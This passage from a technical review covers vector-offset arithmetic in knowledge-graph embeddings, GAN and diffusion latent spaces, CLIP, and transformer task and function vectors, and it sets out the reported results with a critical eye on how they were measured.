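| Related verbs (*hatch*, *incubate*) | R | 87 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Team plays against team | R | 76 | 84 | 90 | 89 |
| More general term (*land reform*, *reform*) | S | 2 | 20 | 19 | 28 |
| Chemical is a type of chemical | S | 23 | 43 | 49 | 60 |
| Topic (*quark*, *physics*) | C | 19 | 43 | 42 | 53 |
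| Has part (*aircraft*, *cabin*) | C | 4 | 31 | 28 | 35 |
| All of WN18RR | | 38 | 52 | 51 | 57 |
| All of NELL-995 | | 36 | 48 | 51 | 52 |

The pattern mostly fits the prediction. DistMult matches or beats MuRE on several type R relations, while MuRE usually leads on types S and C. But the largest improvement comes from replacing TransE with the version of MuRE that also has only an offset. This gained 14 points on WN18RR, and adding the matrix gained another 5. Most of TransE's deficit in this test therefore came from its lack of biases and its different loss, not from the missing matrix.

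Other features of the relations could also produce the pattern. In WN18RR, every relation of type S or C is almost perfectly hierarchical, while those of type R are mostly not. Allen and colleagues note that none of these models handles hierarchies well. Some of the test sets also contain only 24 or 26 facts.

The case for offsets is stronger when a model classifies single facts as true or false. For the relation between a word and a more general term, MuRE classified 22% of the facts kept out of training as true, its offset-only version 15%, and DistMult 2%. However, the offset-only version also classified many facts missing from the graph as true. Allen and colleagues checked a sample and estimated that 31% of these were correct, compared with 73% for MuRE.

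Consistent with the theory, MuRE learned shorter offsets for the three type R relations in WN18RR (lengths of 0.69 to 0.97) than for all the other relations (1.03 to 2.11). This also fits the finding that synonyms have almost no shared direction in word2vec. In TransE the lengths overlap, since the offset for "also see" (type R) is longer than the one for "has part" (type C).

Allen and colleagues left out FB15k-237 because nearly all its relations are type C. For such relations, the theory would favour models with both a matrix and an offset, but RESCAL, which has only a matrix, scored highest on that set in Ruffinelli and colleagues' comparison. This does not clearly contradict the theory, because a full matrix can reproduce an offset if one coordinate has the same value for every entity. DistMult's diagonal matrix cannot do this, yet DistMult still scored three points higher than TransE.

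## Adding and subtracting attributes in image generators and CLIP

Nothing in an image generator's training forces attributes to be offsets, as TransE's training does for relations. If adding a fixed vector puts a smile on many different faces, that is a by-product of learning to draw faces.

Unlike the test for words, the test for image generators needs no list of candidates or exclusion rule, because a generator can draw a picture from the exact target point. But somebody has to judge whether the picture shows the right thing, and much of the evidence consists of pictures that researchers chose to print.

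### How a generator turns a vector into a picture

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Neither network needs labels such as "smiling" or "wearing glasses".

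*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced a design called DCGAN. Its generator starts from a latent vector of 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. A matrix multiplication converts this vector into a small grid with many channels, and four more layers enlarge the grid into a 64 × 64 pixel picture. Nearby latent vectors produce similar pictures. In a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, moving gradually from one latent vector to another made a large window appear in a room that had none.

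### Smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

Radford and colleagues also trained a DCGAN on about 350,000 faces cropped from web photographs. They picked out generated faces that showed a smiling woman, a neutral woman and a neutral man, and averaged the latent vectors of three examples of each. The generator then drew a smiling man from the vector

$$z_{\text{smiling woman}}-z_{\text{neutral woman}}+z_{\text{neutral man}}.$$

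They added a little random noise to this vector to generate eight more faces. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap because the faces did not line up.

The results were unstable with a single example of each kind. Radford and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that one smiling woman differs from one neutral woman in hair, lighting and pose as well as expression. Averaging reduces these accidental differences, just as averaging ten word pairs improved Mikolov and colleagues' offsets.

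Averaging also keeps more of the result's coordinates within the range used to train the generator. Suppose that the coordinates of all the examples are drawn independently and uniformly from that range. When we add two example vectors and subtract a third, about a third of the resulting coordinates fall outside it. If each of the three vectors is instead an average of three examples, only about 8% do.

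In another experiment, Radford and colleagues computed a "turn" vector from four averaged samples by subtracting faces looking one way from faces looking the other way. They report that adding this vector in steps to random faces reliably changed their pose. This is a better test of a shared offset because the vector was applied to faces that were not used to compute it. They give no success rate for either experiment.

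Later repetitions have the same weakness. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes a DCGAN example in which man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses gives a woman with glasses. *GANspection* (2019) repeats the smile experiment on a newer GAN, PGGAN, and concludes from the pictures that the ability generalises across GANs. The pictures show that the arithmetic can work on more than one network, but not how often it fails.

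### Directions from a linear classifier

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) used half a million generated faces, instead of a few hand-picked ones, to find a direction for glasses in PGGAN.

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors of 512 numbers.
2. Score every face with a separate network that recognises glasses.
3. Take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
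4. Train a linear classifier on 70% of these to predict from the latent vector alone whether the face has glasses.

The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in many dimensions. Its normal vector $n$, scaled to length 1, points straight across the boundary from faces without glasses to faces with them. An edit moves a face in this direction:

$$z_{\text{edited}}=z+\alpha n.$$

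This is an offset whose size $\alpha$ the user chooses. Shen and colleagues found such directions for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.

The five classifiers were right 95.6% to 100% of the time on the remaining high- and low-scoring faces, which were the easiest cases by design. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. The 80.1% accuracy for glasses may overstate how well the method works, because glasses are rare among PGGAN's faces and always answering "no glasses" could score higher.

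### Entangled attributes

Some of the directions overlap. The cosine was 0.38 between the directions for age and glasses, 0.49 between age and gender, and 0.52 between gender and glasses. The pose and smile directions had cosines within 0.10 of zero with every other direction. The attributes of the generated faces had similar correlations, for example 0.35 between age and glasses. Shen and colleagues trace this to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

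A cosine of 0.38 means that moving one unit towards glasses also moves the face 0.38 units towards old age. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the glasses direction that lies along the age direction:

$$n'_{\text{glasses}}=n_{\text{glasses}}-(n_{\text{glasses}}\cdot n_{\text{age}})\,n_{\text{age}}.$$

The new direction is perpendicular to the age direction, so moving along it leaves the face at the same distance from the age boundary. Its length is 92% of the original direction's, because $\sqrt{1-0.38^2}=0.92$. In the paper's examples, the original direction adds glasses but also changes the person's age and gender, while a direction with the age and gender components removed adds only the glasses. Shen and colleagues support this correction with pictures rather than a count of successful edits.

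The correction fails when the directions are perpendicular but the attributes still change together. StyleGAN, a newer GAN, first maps the latent vector to a second space, $\mathcal W$, where attributes are usually easier to separate. Making a face older in this space could still add glasses. Shen and colleagues found that the age direction included glasses but was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so the projection subtracted almost nothing.

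A follow-up paper, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), measured side effects by scoring 2,000 generated faces before and after each edit. In $\mathcal W$, edits increased the score of the intended attribute by 0.41 for glasses and up to 0.54 for age. In PGGAN, adding glasses also increased the age score considerably, but making a face older hardly changed the glasses score. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this difference.

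They also used a face recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the person's identity. The table gives the distance between the faces before and after the edit, from 0 to 1, where higher means less alike.

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, original latent space | StyleGAN, $\mathcal W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
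| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Of the edited attributes, a smile changes identity least in every latent space. Editing age in $\mathcal W$ changes identity much less than editing it in StyleGAN's original latent space, but editing pose in $\mathcal W$ changes it slightly more. Part of the measured change may come from the face recogniser, because glasses and a turned head also make real people harder to recognise.

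Straight-line edits work only over a limited distance. In PGGAN, once the latent vector was more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. A random latent vector has less than a one in a million chance of being that far from the boundary, so these edits leave the region the generator was trained on. Shen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear edits could solve this.

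### The middle layer of diffusion models

Most image generators since then have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually over many steps. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates for their latent space: the initial noise, the representation of the text prompt, the compressed image that some models work on, and the network's internal states, which change at every step.

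Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edit images by changing an internal state of the diffusion model. The network that removes the noise, a U-Net, compresses the image to a small grid and then expands it again. Kwon and colleagues use the name h-space for the space of values where the grid is smallest. An edit adds a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the state $h_t$ in this space at denoising step $t$.

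Their method adds this vector in only one part of the calculation. As *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes it, each step combines a prediction $P_t$ of the finished image with a term $D_t$ that keeps some of the noise. Leaving out any fresh random noise, the edited step is

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t)+D_t(h_t),$$

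where $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is a number that sets how much noise should remain. The network has to run twice at each step, once with the edit and once without. However, *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) compared pictures made with and without this split, and found that simply making the added vector longer gave very similar edits at a lower cost.

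Kwon and colleagues claim that the same vector has the same effect on different images and at different steps, and that the effect grows linearly with the vector's length. They use models that generate faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. They measure how strongly edits act during different parts of generation and how much image quality suffers, but neither measure gives the share of images that change as intended.

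Directions found without labels don't fit the claim as well. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), each direction initially applied to just one image. The directions for different images overlapped substantially, so averaging similar ones gave directions that could be used on more images. But an average can point outside the set of directions that meaningfully change a particular image, so a shared offset is an approximation here too.

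### Directions described in words

All these methods need examples or a classifier for every attribute, or someone to look at the directions and name them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to describe the edit in words. It has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns texts into vectors of the same size. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images paired with text, so that an image's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the vector of its own text than with those of other texts.

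Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, used CLIP to control StyleGAN. To make hair blond, for instance, they take the difference between the vectors for "face with blond hair" and "face with hair". They average this difference over many sentence templates, such as "a bad photo of a …" and "a painting of a …", which makes it less dependent on the wording. In symbols,

$$\Delta t=\text{average over templates }p\text{ of }\big[\text{CLIP}(p,t^*)-\text{CLIP}(p,t)\big],$$

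where $t$ is the neutral text and $t^*$ the target text.

This vector is in CLIP's space, so StyleGAN cannot use it directly. Patashnik and colleagues change each of StyleGAN's style channels separately in a set of images and record the average change in the images' CLIP vectors. An edit then uses the channels whose effect best matches $\Delta t$. Measuring these effects takes about four hours, after which an edit takes 72 milliseconds. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) points out that the user has to supply the neutral text as well as the target.

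The method assumes that a change in the text and the same change in an image correspond to roughly the same direction in CLIP's space. Patashnik and colleagues expect this to be true only in "well trained areas" of the space.

StyleCLIP measured how similar edits are across faces, using a different version of the method in which a network trained on one text prompt produces a separate edit for each face. The average cosine between the edits for different faces ranged from 0.73 for "purple hair" to 0.84 for "Afro" and "curly" hair, far higher than between word2vec offsets. But a single network produced all the edits for each prompt, and a network that ignored the face would score 1. The high cosines therefore show that one direction is nearly enough for the trained network, but they don't show that natural changes in faces are this parallel.

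*DiffusionCLIP* (2021) describes a way to train for the agreement that StyleCLIP assumes. If $\Delta I$ is the change in the image's CLIP vector and $\Delta T$ the change in the text's, training reduces

$$1-\cos(\Delta I,\Delta T).$$

As in TransE, the parallelogram is then the goal of training.

DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022, generates pictures from CLIP image vectors. To edit a picture, its developers rotated the picture's vector part of the way towards the difference between two captions' CLIP vectors and generated a new picture from the result. They showed the method with examples, such as a photograph of a cat gradually turning into a drawing.

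### The gap between images and texts

Text differences are more useful than single text vectors because CLIP's images and texts occupy separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues named this the modality gap in 2022. In the simplest case, every image vector has the form $m+c$ and every text vector the form $n+c$, where $c$ represents the content and $m$ and $n$ are the same for all images and all texts. Adding a text vector to an image vector then also adds $n$, which moves the result out of the image region. If we subtract one text from another, $n$ cancels:

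$$(m+c_i)+(n+c^*)-(n+c)=m+c_i+c^*-c.$$

The result is in the image region, with the source content replaced by the target content. (CLIP also rescales its vectors to length 1, so this cancellation is never quite exact.)

The same formula can search a collection of existing images. Given a picture of a cat on a sofa, we might add *dog*, subtract *cat* and look for a picture of a dog on a sofa. If $i$ is the source image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit, the search ranks each image $x$ by

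$$x\cdot i+\lambda\,(x\cdot t^*-x\cdot t).$$

This is Levy and Goldberg's sum of three similarities, except that one similarity is now between two images and the others are between an image and a text. These two kinds of similarity can vary over different ranges. If $\lambda$ is too small, the best match is an image much like the original, and if it is too large, the best match is an image of a dog that need not resemble the original.

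Couairon and colleagues tested this search in 2022 on about 6,000 images and 18,000 requested changes, using another model to check whether each retrieved image showed the change. This test is stricter than a gallery of edited pictures because it also counts failures. Unmodified CLIP vectors were poorly suited to the task, but fine-tuning on captioned photographs greatly improved the results.

A constant gap cancels in subtraction, so it cannot be the whole problem. Patashnik and colleagues note that an image has far more attributes than a sentence can describe, and that a sentence fits many different images. An image and its caption therefore differ in their content $c$, and the change between two texts need not match the change between two images.

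### Scenes as sums of objects

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also each have additive structure, which researchers can test without comparing images with texts. Trager and colleagues found in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) that the text vector for a combination of concepts is approximately a sum of one vector per concept. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh studied the same question for scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026).

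Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object by averaging the CLIP vectors of all scenes that contain it, separately for each position in the scene. They used similar averages to estimate vectors for concepts such as *red* and *cube*. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between scene vectors that the sums account for, where 1 would be perfect. The image scores are for one set of computer-generated scenes. As a control, they did the same with untrained networks that had random weights.

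| Scene vector predicted from | Text, untrained | Text, CLIP | Image, untrained | Image, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its objects | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Its separate concepts | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

CLIP's scene vectors are therefore close to sums, and training brings them closer. But sums over whole objects already account for more than half of the variation in the untrained networks, so a good part of the additive structure comes from how the networks process their input. An object's position also matters, since the 0.71 for concepts in images falls to 0.30 without separate averages for each position.

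Uselis and colleagues then edited image vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, for example to replace a red cube with a blue one. On CLEVR, a standard set of computer-generated scenes, the edited vector matched the intended scene essentially every time, and 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of a single object. A classifier that identified the objects from the edited vectors was right 98% of the time, or 86% with the single-object vectors.

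These are measured success rates, unlike most of the results for generators, but the scenes are synthetic and each edit replaces a whole object. A high score shows that a scene's representation is nearly the sum of its objects' representations. The score could be high even if the step from red to blue were different for a cube than for a sphere.

### Binding colours to shapes

In fact, if that step were exactly the same, CLIP could not represent which colour goes with which shape. Write $RC$ for the vector of a red cube, $BS$ for a blue sphere, and so on. An exact parallelogram means that

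$$RC-BC=RS-BS,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad RC+BS=BC+RS.$$

The left side of the second equation represents a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and the right side represents one with a blue cube and a red sphere. If attribute arithmetic were exact and a scene's vector were the sum of its objects' vectors, regardless of their positions, the two scenes would have the same vector and be indistinguishable.

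CLIP does confuse such scenes when it compares images with texts. In an example from *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), the text was "a green square" and the picture contained a red square and a green circle. CLIP's attention went partly to the square, which matched in shape, and partly to the circle, which matched in color.

Newer models still have trouble combining parts, though how much depends on their training. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' accuracy on objects and relations tested separately with their accuracy on both together. The table shows percentages for three of its models at the lowest and highest of three levels of complexity.

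| Model | Level 3, independently | Level 3, jointly | Level 5, independently | Level 5, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 41.3 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 17.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 24.7 | 9.2 |
| CE-CLIP | 38.5 | 49.9 | 23.6 | 33.6 |

OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2 have much lower joint accuracy than independent accuracy. CE-CLIP's joint accuracy is higher than its independent accuracy, so the joint task is not always harder for models that represent each image or text as a single vector.

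CLIP retains some information about which colour belongs to which shape. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found this information in both the image vectors and the text vectors, but in forms that did not match. Training a linear map on the text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, substantially improved the matching on three benchmarks, a correction that a fixed offset cannot make.

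Uselis and colleagues located the pairing of colour and shape more precisely by subtracting parts of CLIP's image vectors. When they subtracted the concept vectors, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for single concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both accuracies to 2% or less, whereas subtracting the wrong objects' vectors reduced them only slightly. CLIP's object vectors must therefore contain something beyond the sum of a colour and a shape.

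Their contents seem to be specific to each combination. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted vectors usually had the right concepts, but the predicted image vectors had the right objects at most 20% of the time. If each combination has its own rule, the image and text networks may not produce matching vectors for a new combination. Uselis and colleagues propose this as a likely cause of CLIP's failures in matching images with texts.

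Models of the same general design can avoid this failure when trained from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes with up to two objects, if training covers enough of the possible objects. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to almost perfect when the share of objects in training increased from 30% to 40%. With only 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half of them. Sums of concept vectors could not predict the successful models' scene vectors well enough to identify the objects, but predictions that also included products of concept vectors could.

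Products help distinguish scenes that pair the same colours and shapes differently. For example, suppose red and cube have the value +1, blue and sphere have the value −1, and each object's vector contains its colour, its shape and their product. A red cube is then (1, 1, 1) and a blue sphere is (−1, −1, 1), so a scene containing both has the sum (0, 0, 2). A scene with a blue cube and a red sphere has the sum (0, 0, −2), which differs only in the product.

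The same product breaks the parallelogram, as it did for *king* and *queen* in Korchinski and colleagues' model. Red cube − blue cube + blue sphere gives (1, −1, 3), while a red sphere is (1, −1, −1). If we shrink the product coordinate to a fifth, the result is only 0.8 from the red sphere and more than 2 from every other object, and the two scenes are still 0.8 apart. Binding is therefore compatible with an approximate offset but not an exact one.

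## Offsets inside transformer language models

A transformer changes its hidden states only by addition. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time. Both add their outputs to the hidden state:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\text{attention}_\ell+\text{feed-forward}_\ell.$$

When a model correctly completes "The capital of Poland is", these additions together produce a hidden state that the output layer decodes as *Warsaw*. "Capital of" is an offset only if the model adds much the same vector for Poland as for China. It might not, because attention heads and feed-forward networks are nonlinear and could add a completely different vector for each country.

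### From Poland to Warsaw

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for such a vector in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one solved example followed by a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They then applied the output layer to the final position's hidden state after every layer. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives the token the model would predict if it had no further layers.

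For the Poland question, the early layers decode as nonsense. *Poland* is the top token in layers 15 to 18, and *Warsaw* is the top token from layer 19 to the end. Merullo and colleagues found the same two stages, first the subject and then the answer, in most of the models they tried, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. The stages also appeared when the task was to capitalise a word or put a verb in the past tense. The switch to the answer typically came about two thirds of the way through the layers.

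A newer model shows similar stages for some facts but not others. *MicroLens* (2026) examined prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. For 92% of the American cities, the state became readable at the last token before its capital did, typically at layers 23 and 27 of 34. For cities elsewhere, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as we would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. The order of the stages doesn't show whether the model gets from one to the next by adding a vector.

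To test that, Merullo and colleagues took the output of the feed-forward network in layer 19, where *Poland* turned into *Warsaw*, and used it to replace the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a text that had nothing to do with capitals. The text repeated the words "table mug free China", so the model would normally continue with *China*. If the vector represents "capital of", the model should instead predict *Beijing*. They did the same with one vector for capitalising and one for the past tense.

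| Task | Intended word ranked first (%) | No real effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3 | 37 |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5 | 4 |
| Past tense | 7.8 | 19 |

These success rates are low, but the vectors usually moved the prediction in the right direction. The correct capital rose from roughly tenth place to third on average, and the correct past tense from about seventh to third. Although the vector for countries was taken from a single question, it also worked on American states, whose capitals rose from about 17th to fourth.

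Replacing the output of only one layer raised the right word's rank, but not to first. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model adds similar vectors over several layers, so the offset would be their sum.

Subtracting a vector instead of adding it also tests whether it acts as an offset. Removing the feed-forward networks from the top third of GPT-2 Medium reduced accuracy on a task with capitalised answers from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to zero. Subtraction reportedly turns capitals into lower case, as it should if the vector is an offset.

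The same vector can work for every country because, as in TransE's ranking, a word's score is roughly the sum of two parts. The added vector can raise the scores of all capitals equally, while the hidden state that decodes as *China* raises the scores of words associated with China. If the association between a country and its capital is too weak, we would therefore expect the model to name the wrong city, as it did in some failed cases, such as *Vienna* for Armenia.

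### Where the mechanism is missing

Results on six further tasks suggest that the model doesn't process all relations this way. GPT-2 Medium named people's nationalities correctly 73% of the time and countries' languages 71% of the time, but the subject never became prominent in the middle layers. Nor did it when the model named animals' broader categories. In all three relations, several subjects can share an object, which rules out an exact offset. The two stages did appear when the model added *un-* to adjectives, but they were mostly absent when it formed plural nouns, even though each noun has its own plural.

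This evidence is weaker than the evidence for capitals because it comes from decoding the layers. Showing that a fixed vector fails for nationalities would require inserting one. The model's high accuracy means that it has some other way to recall these facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it may retrieve the answer at the subject's position and then copy it to the end of the prompt, a mechanism other researchers had described.

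The model also skips the subject stage when it can copy the answer from the prompt. If the prompt states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, *Warsaw* is the top token by layer 16, and *Poland* is not the top token at any earlier layer. Removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, the largest model in the study, reduced accuracy to 1% on a task that required a capitalised form absent from the prompt. When the model could copy the answer, accuracy fell by only 17%.

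Results also differ between models. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but those for capital cities and past tenses had much weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so the weaker effects may come from a poor choice of layers for GPT-J. They may also reflect a real difference in how GPT-J recalls capital cities.

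### Task vectors

Vectors taken from example prompts can also make a model apply a relation, with much higher accuracy. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with *Yellow*, and separated learning the task from applying it.

1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as *Plum*, and an arrow. Record the arrow's hidden state after a middle layer. This is the task vector.
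2. Run the model on *Corn* and an arrow, without any examples.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the task vector, and let the remaining layers run.

Across 18 tasks, including countries and capitals, models given the vector instead of the examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%.

A task vector can override examples of a different task. When the examples showed how to return the last item of a list, a task vector for returning the first item made LLaMA 7B return the first item 78% of the time.

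A fixed vector produces the right answers here, but it is not an offset from *corn* to *yellow*. The task vector comes from a prompt that doesn't contain *Corn*, and it replaces the arrow's hidden state instead of being added to it. The arrow's new state therefore contains nothing about corn. Later layers have to get that information from the position of *Corn* and find the colour, and they may use any computation to do so.

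### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the attention heads that carry information about the task. For each head, they averaged its output over many prompts with examples of one task. They then gave the model prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. In GPT-J they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

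$$v_t=\sum_{\text{selected heads}}\bar a^{\,t}.$$

Unlike a task vector, a function vector is added to the existing hidden state, usually about a third of the way through the layers. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of the questions correctly on average. The first column of numbers below gives its accuracy with the function vector on only the questions it could answer when given ten examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, function vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 84%.

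| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

This method adds the same vector for every subject, so it looks more like an offset than Hendel and colleagues' method does. Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think it works differently from an offset.

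Antonyms are the simplest case. No single offset can turn *big* into *small* and also *small* into *big*, as with *sofa* and *couch*, yet one function vector produces antonyms almost half the time.

Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones. A vector that moved the hidden state straight to the answer should still work late in the model, because each layer only adds to what is already there. The vectors that Merullo and colleagues found behave this way, with their strongest effects in later layers. Function vectors must instead trigger computations in the layers that follow.

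The remaining argument concerns the words that the vectors promote. Applying the output layer to the function vector for capitals gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*. If the vector only promoted such words, another vector that promoted them equally should work just as well. To test this, Todd and colleagues built vectors that matched the original's probabilities for its top 100 words or for the entire vocabulary. The last two columns of the table show the results.

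This argument is less convincing than the others. Fifty thousand probabilities almost determine the direction of a vector with about four thousand numbers, so matching all of them perfectly would nearly reproduce the original vector. The lower scores in the last column may reflect only small errors in the match. Matching just the top 100 words is a better test. The vector rebuilt that way hardly works for antonyms or French, but keeps more than half of the accuracy for capitals, so promoting the names of capitals may account for a good part of that function vector's effect.

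### Adding and subtracting functions

Function vectors can themselves form parallelograms. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first or the last one, or name its capital. Todd and colleagues calculated a vector for naming the last country's capital from the other three tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last copy}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 15% with a function vector extracted directly and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic gave only 7% accuracy for antonyms and 6% for French translations. Where the arithmetic works, the regular offset is between the tasks of copying a country's name and naming its capital. Later layers must still map the country to the capital.

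How language models form and use task vectors remains unclear. Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain it, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood. According to *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), feed-forward networks can act as decoders that apply the inferred function to a new input, which agrees with Todd and colleagues' finding about layers.

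The effect of examples may also be different for each question, which a fixed vector cannot represent. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared the final hidden state for a question with examples, $h_{\text{ex}}$, and without them, $h_0$. They fitted a matrix $W$ to predict the difference:

$$h_{\text{ex}}-h_0\approx Wh_0.$$

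The model then uses $h_0+Wh_0$, a linear map of its original state $h_0$. On eight classification benchmarks and five language models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task vectors. But the earlier methods also take their vectors from different parts of the model, so the matrix $W$ may not be responsible for the whole improvement. The tasks, such as classifying news by topic, also differ from recalling a country's capital.

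### Analogies between hidden states

All these experiments change what a model computes. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, instead tested whether a model's hidden states for different words form parallelograms, as word2vec's vectors sometimes do. They used Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, and mainly the relations in the Google set.

They put each word at the end of a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the hidden state at its last token. For Greece : Athens :: China : ?, they calculated *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* and looked for the nearest word. The candidates were only the words in that relation's list, which makes the test easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. However, the candidates included the input words, which 3CosAdd normally excludes, and this makes the test harder.

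Accuracy on capitals was 47% with raw hidden states. Feucht and colleagues suspected that information unrelated to meaning was lowering it. The hidden state for *Athens* also represents its spelling, and the change in first letter from *Greece* to *Athens* doesn't help predict the change from *China* to *Beijing*. To compare only the parts that represent meaning, they identified those parts using attention heads that copy words.

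Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, had identified these heads using words made of several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which consists of *w*, *ax* and *wing*. They put *waxwing* after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that the model would expect *waxwing* again. Next, they took one head's output from the end of the repeated string, just before *w* was due, and inserted it into a prompt that had not contained the whole word earlier. They then measured the probability of *ax*, two tokens ahead. A head that increases this probability is probably copying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads.

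They also found token induction heads, which copy only the next token and work even on nonsense text. Disabling the concept heads in Llama-2-7b reduced its accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense. Disabling the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense but did not impair the tasks about meaning.

An attention head multiplies the hidden states that it reads by a value matrix $V$ and an output matrix $O$, so the product $OV$ determines what it can pass on. Feucht, Wallace and Bau added these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

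$$L=\sum_{\text{80 heads}}OV.$$

Feucht and colleagues call $L$ the concept lens. When they multiplied every word's hidden state by $L$ before doing the arithmetic, accuracy on capitals rose from 47% to 80%, about as high as when the model answers the same questions with five examples in the prompt. A token lens, built from the token heads, raised accuracy on spelling relations. For present participles (*code* : *coding*), they report an increase from about 30% with raw hidden states to about 80%.

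Because $L$ is linear, it makes no difference whether we multiply by it before or after adding and subtracting the words. It only changes which differences between vectors count when we look for the nearest word. For a subject $s$ and an object $o$, the relation then has the form

$$Ls+r\approx Lo,$$

which is TransR's formula and close to the one that Allen and colleagues derived for relations that need both a matrix and an offset. But TransR learns its matrix from the relation's own facts, while the heads behind $L$ were chosen for copying words. The improvement is therefore not a result of fitting a matrix to capitals.

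The other relations mostly follow the division between meaning and spelling:

- The concept lens works best for semantic relations such as capitals and family words that differ in gender.
- Either lens works for plural nouns, but only the token lens works for plural verbs, perhaps because these have more to do with grammatical agreement than meaning.
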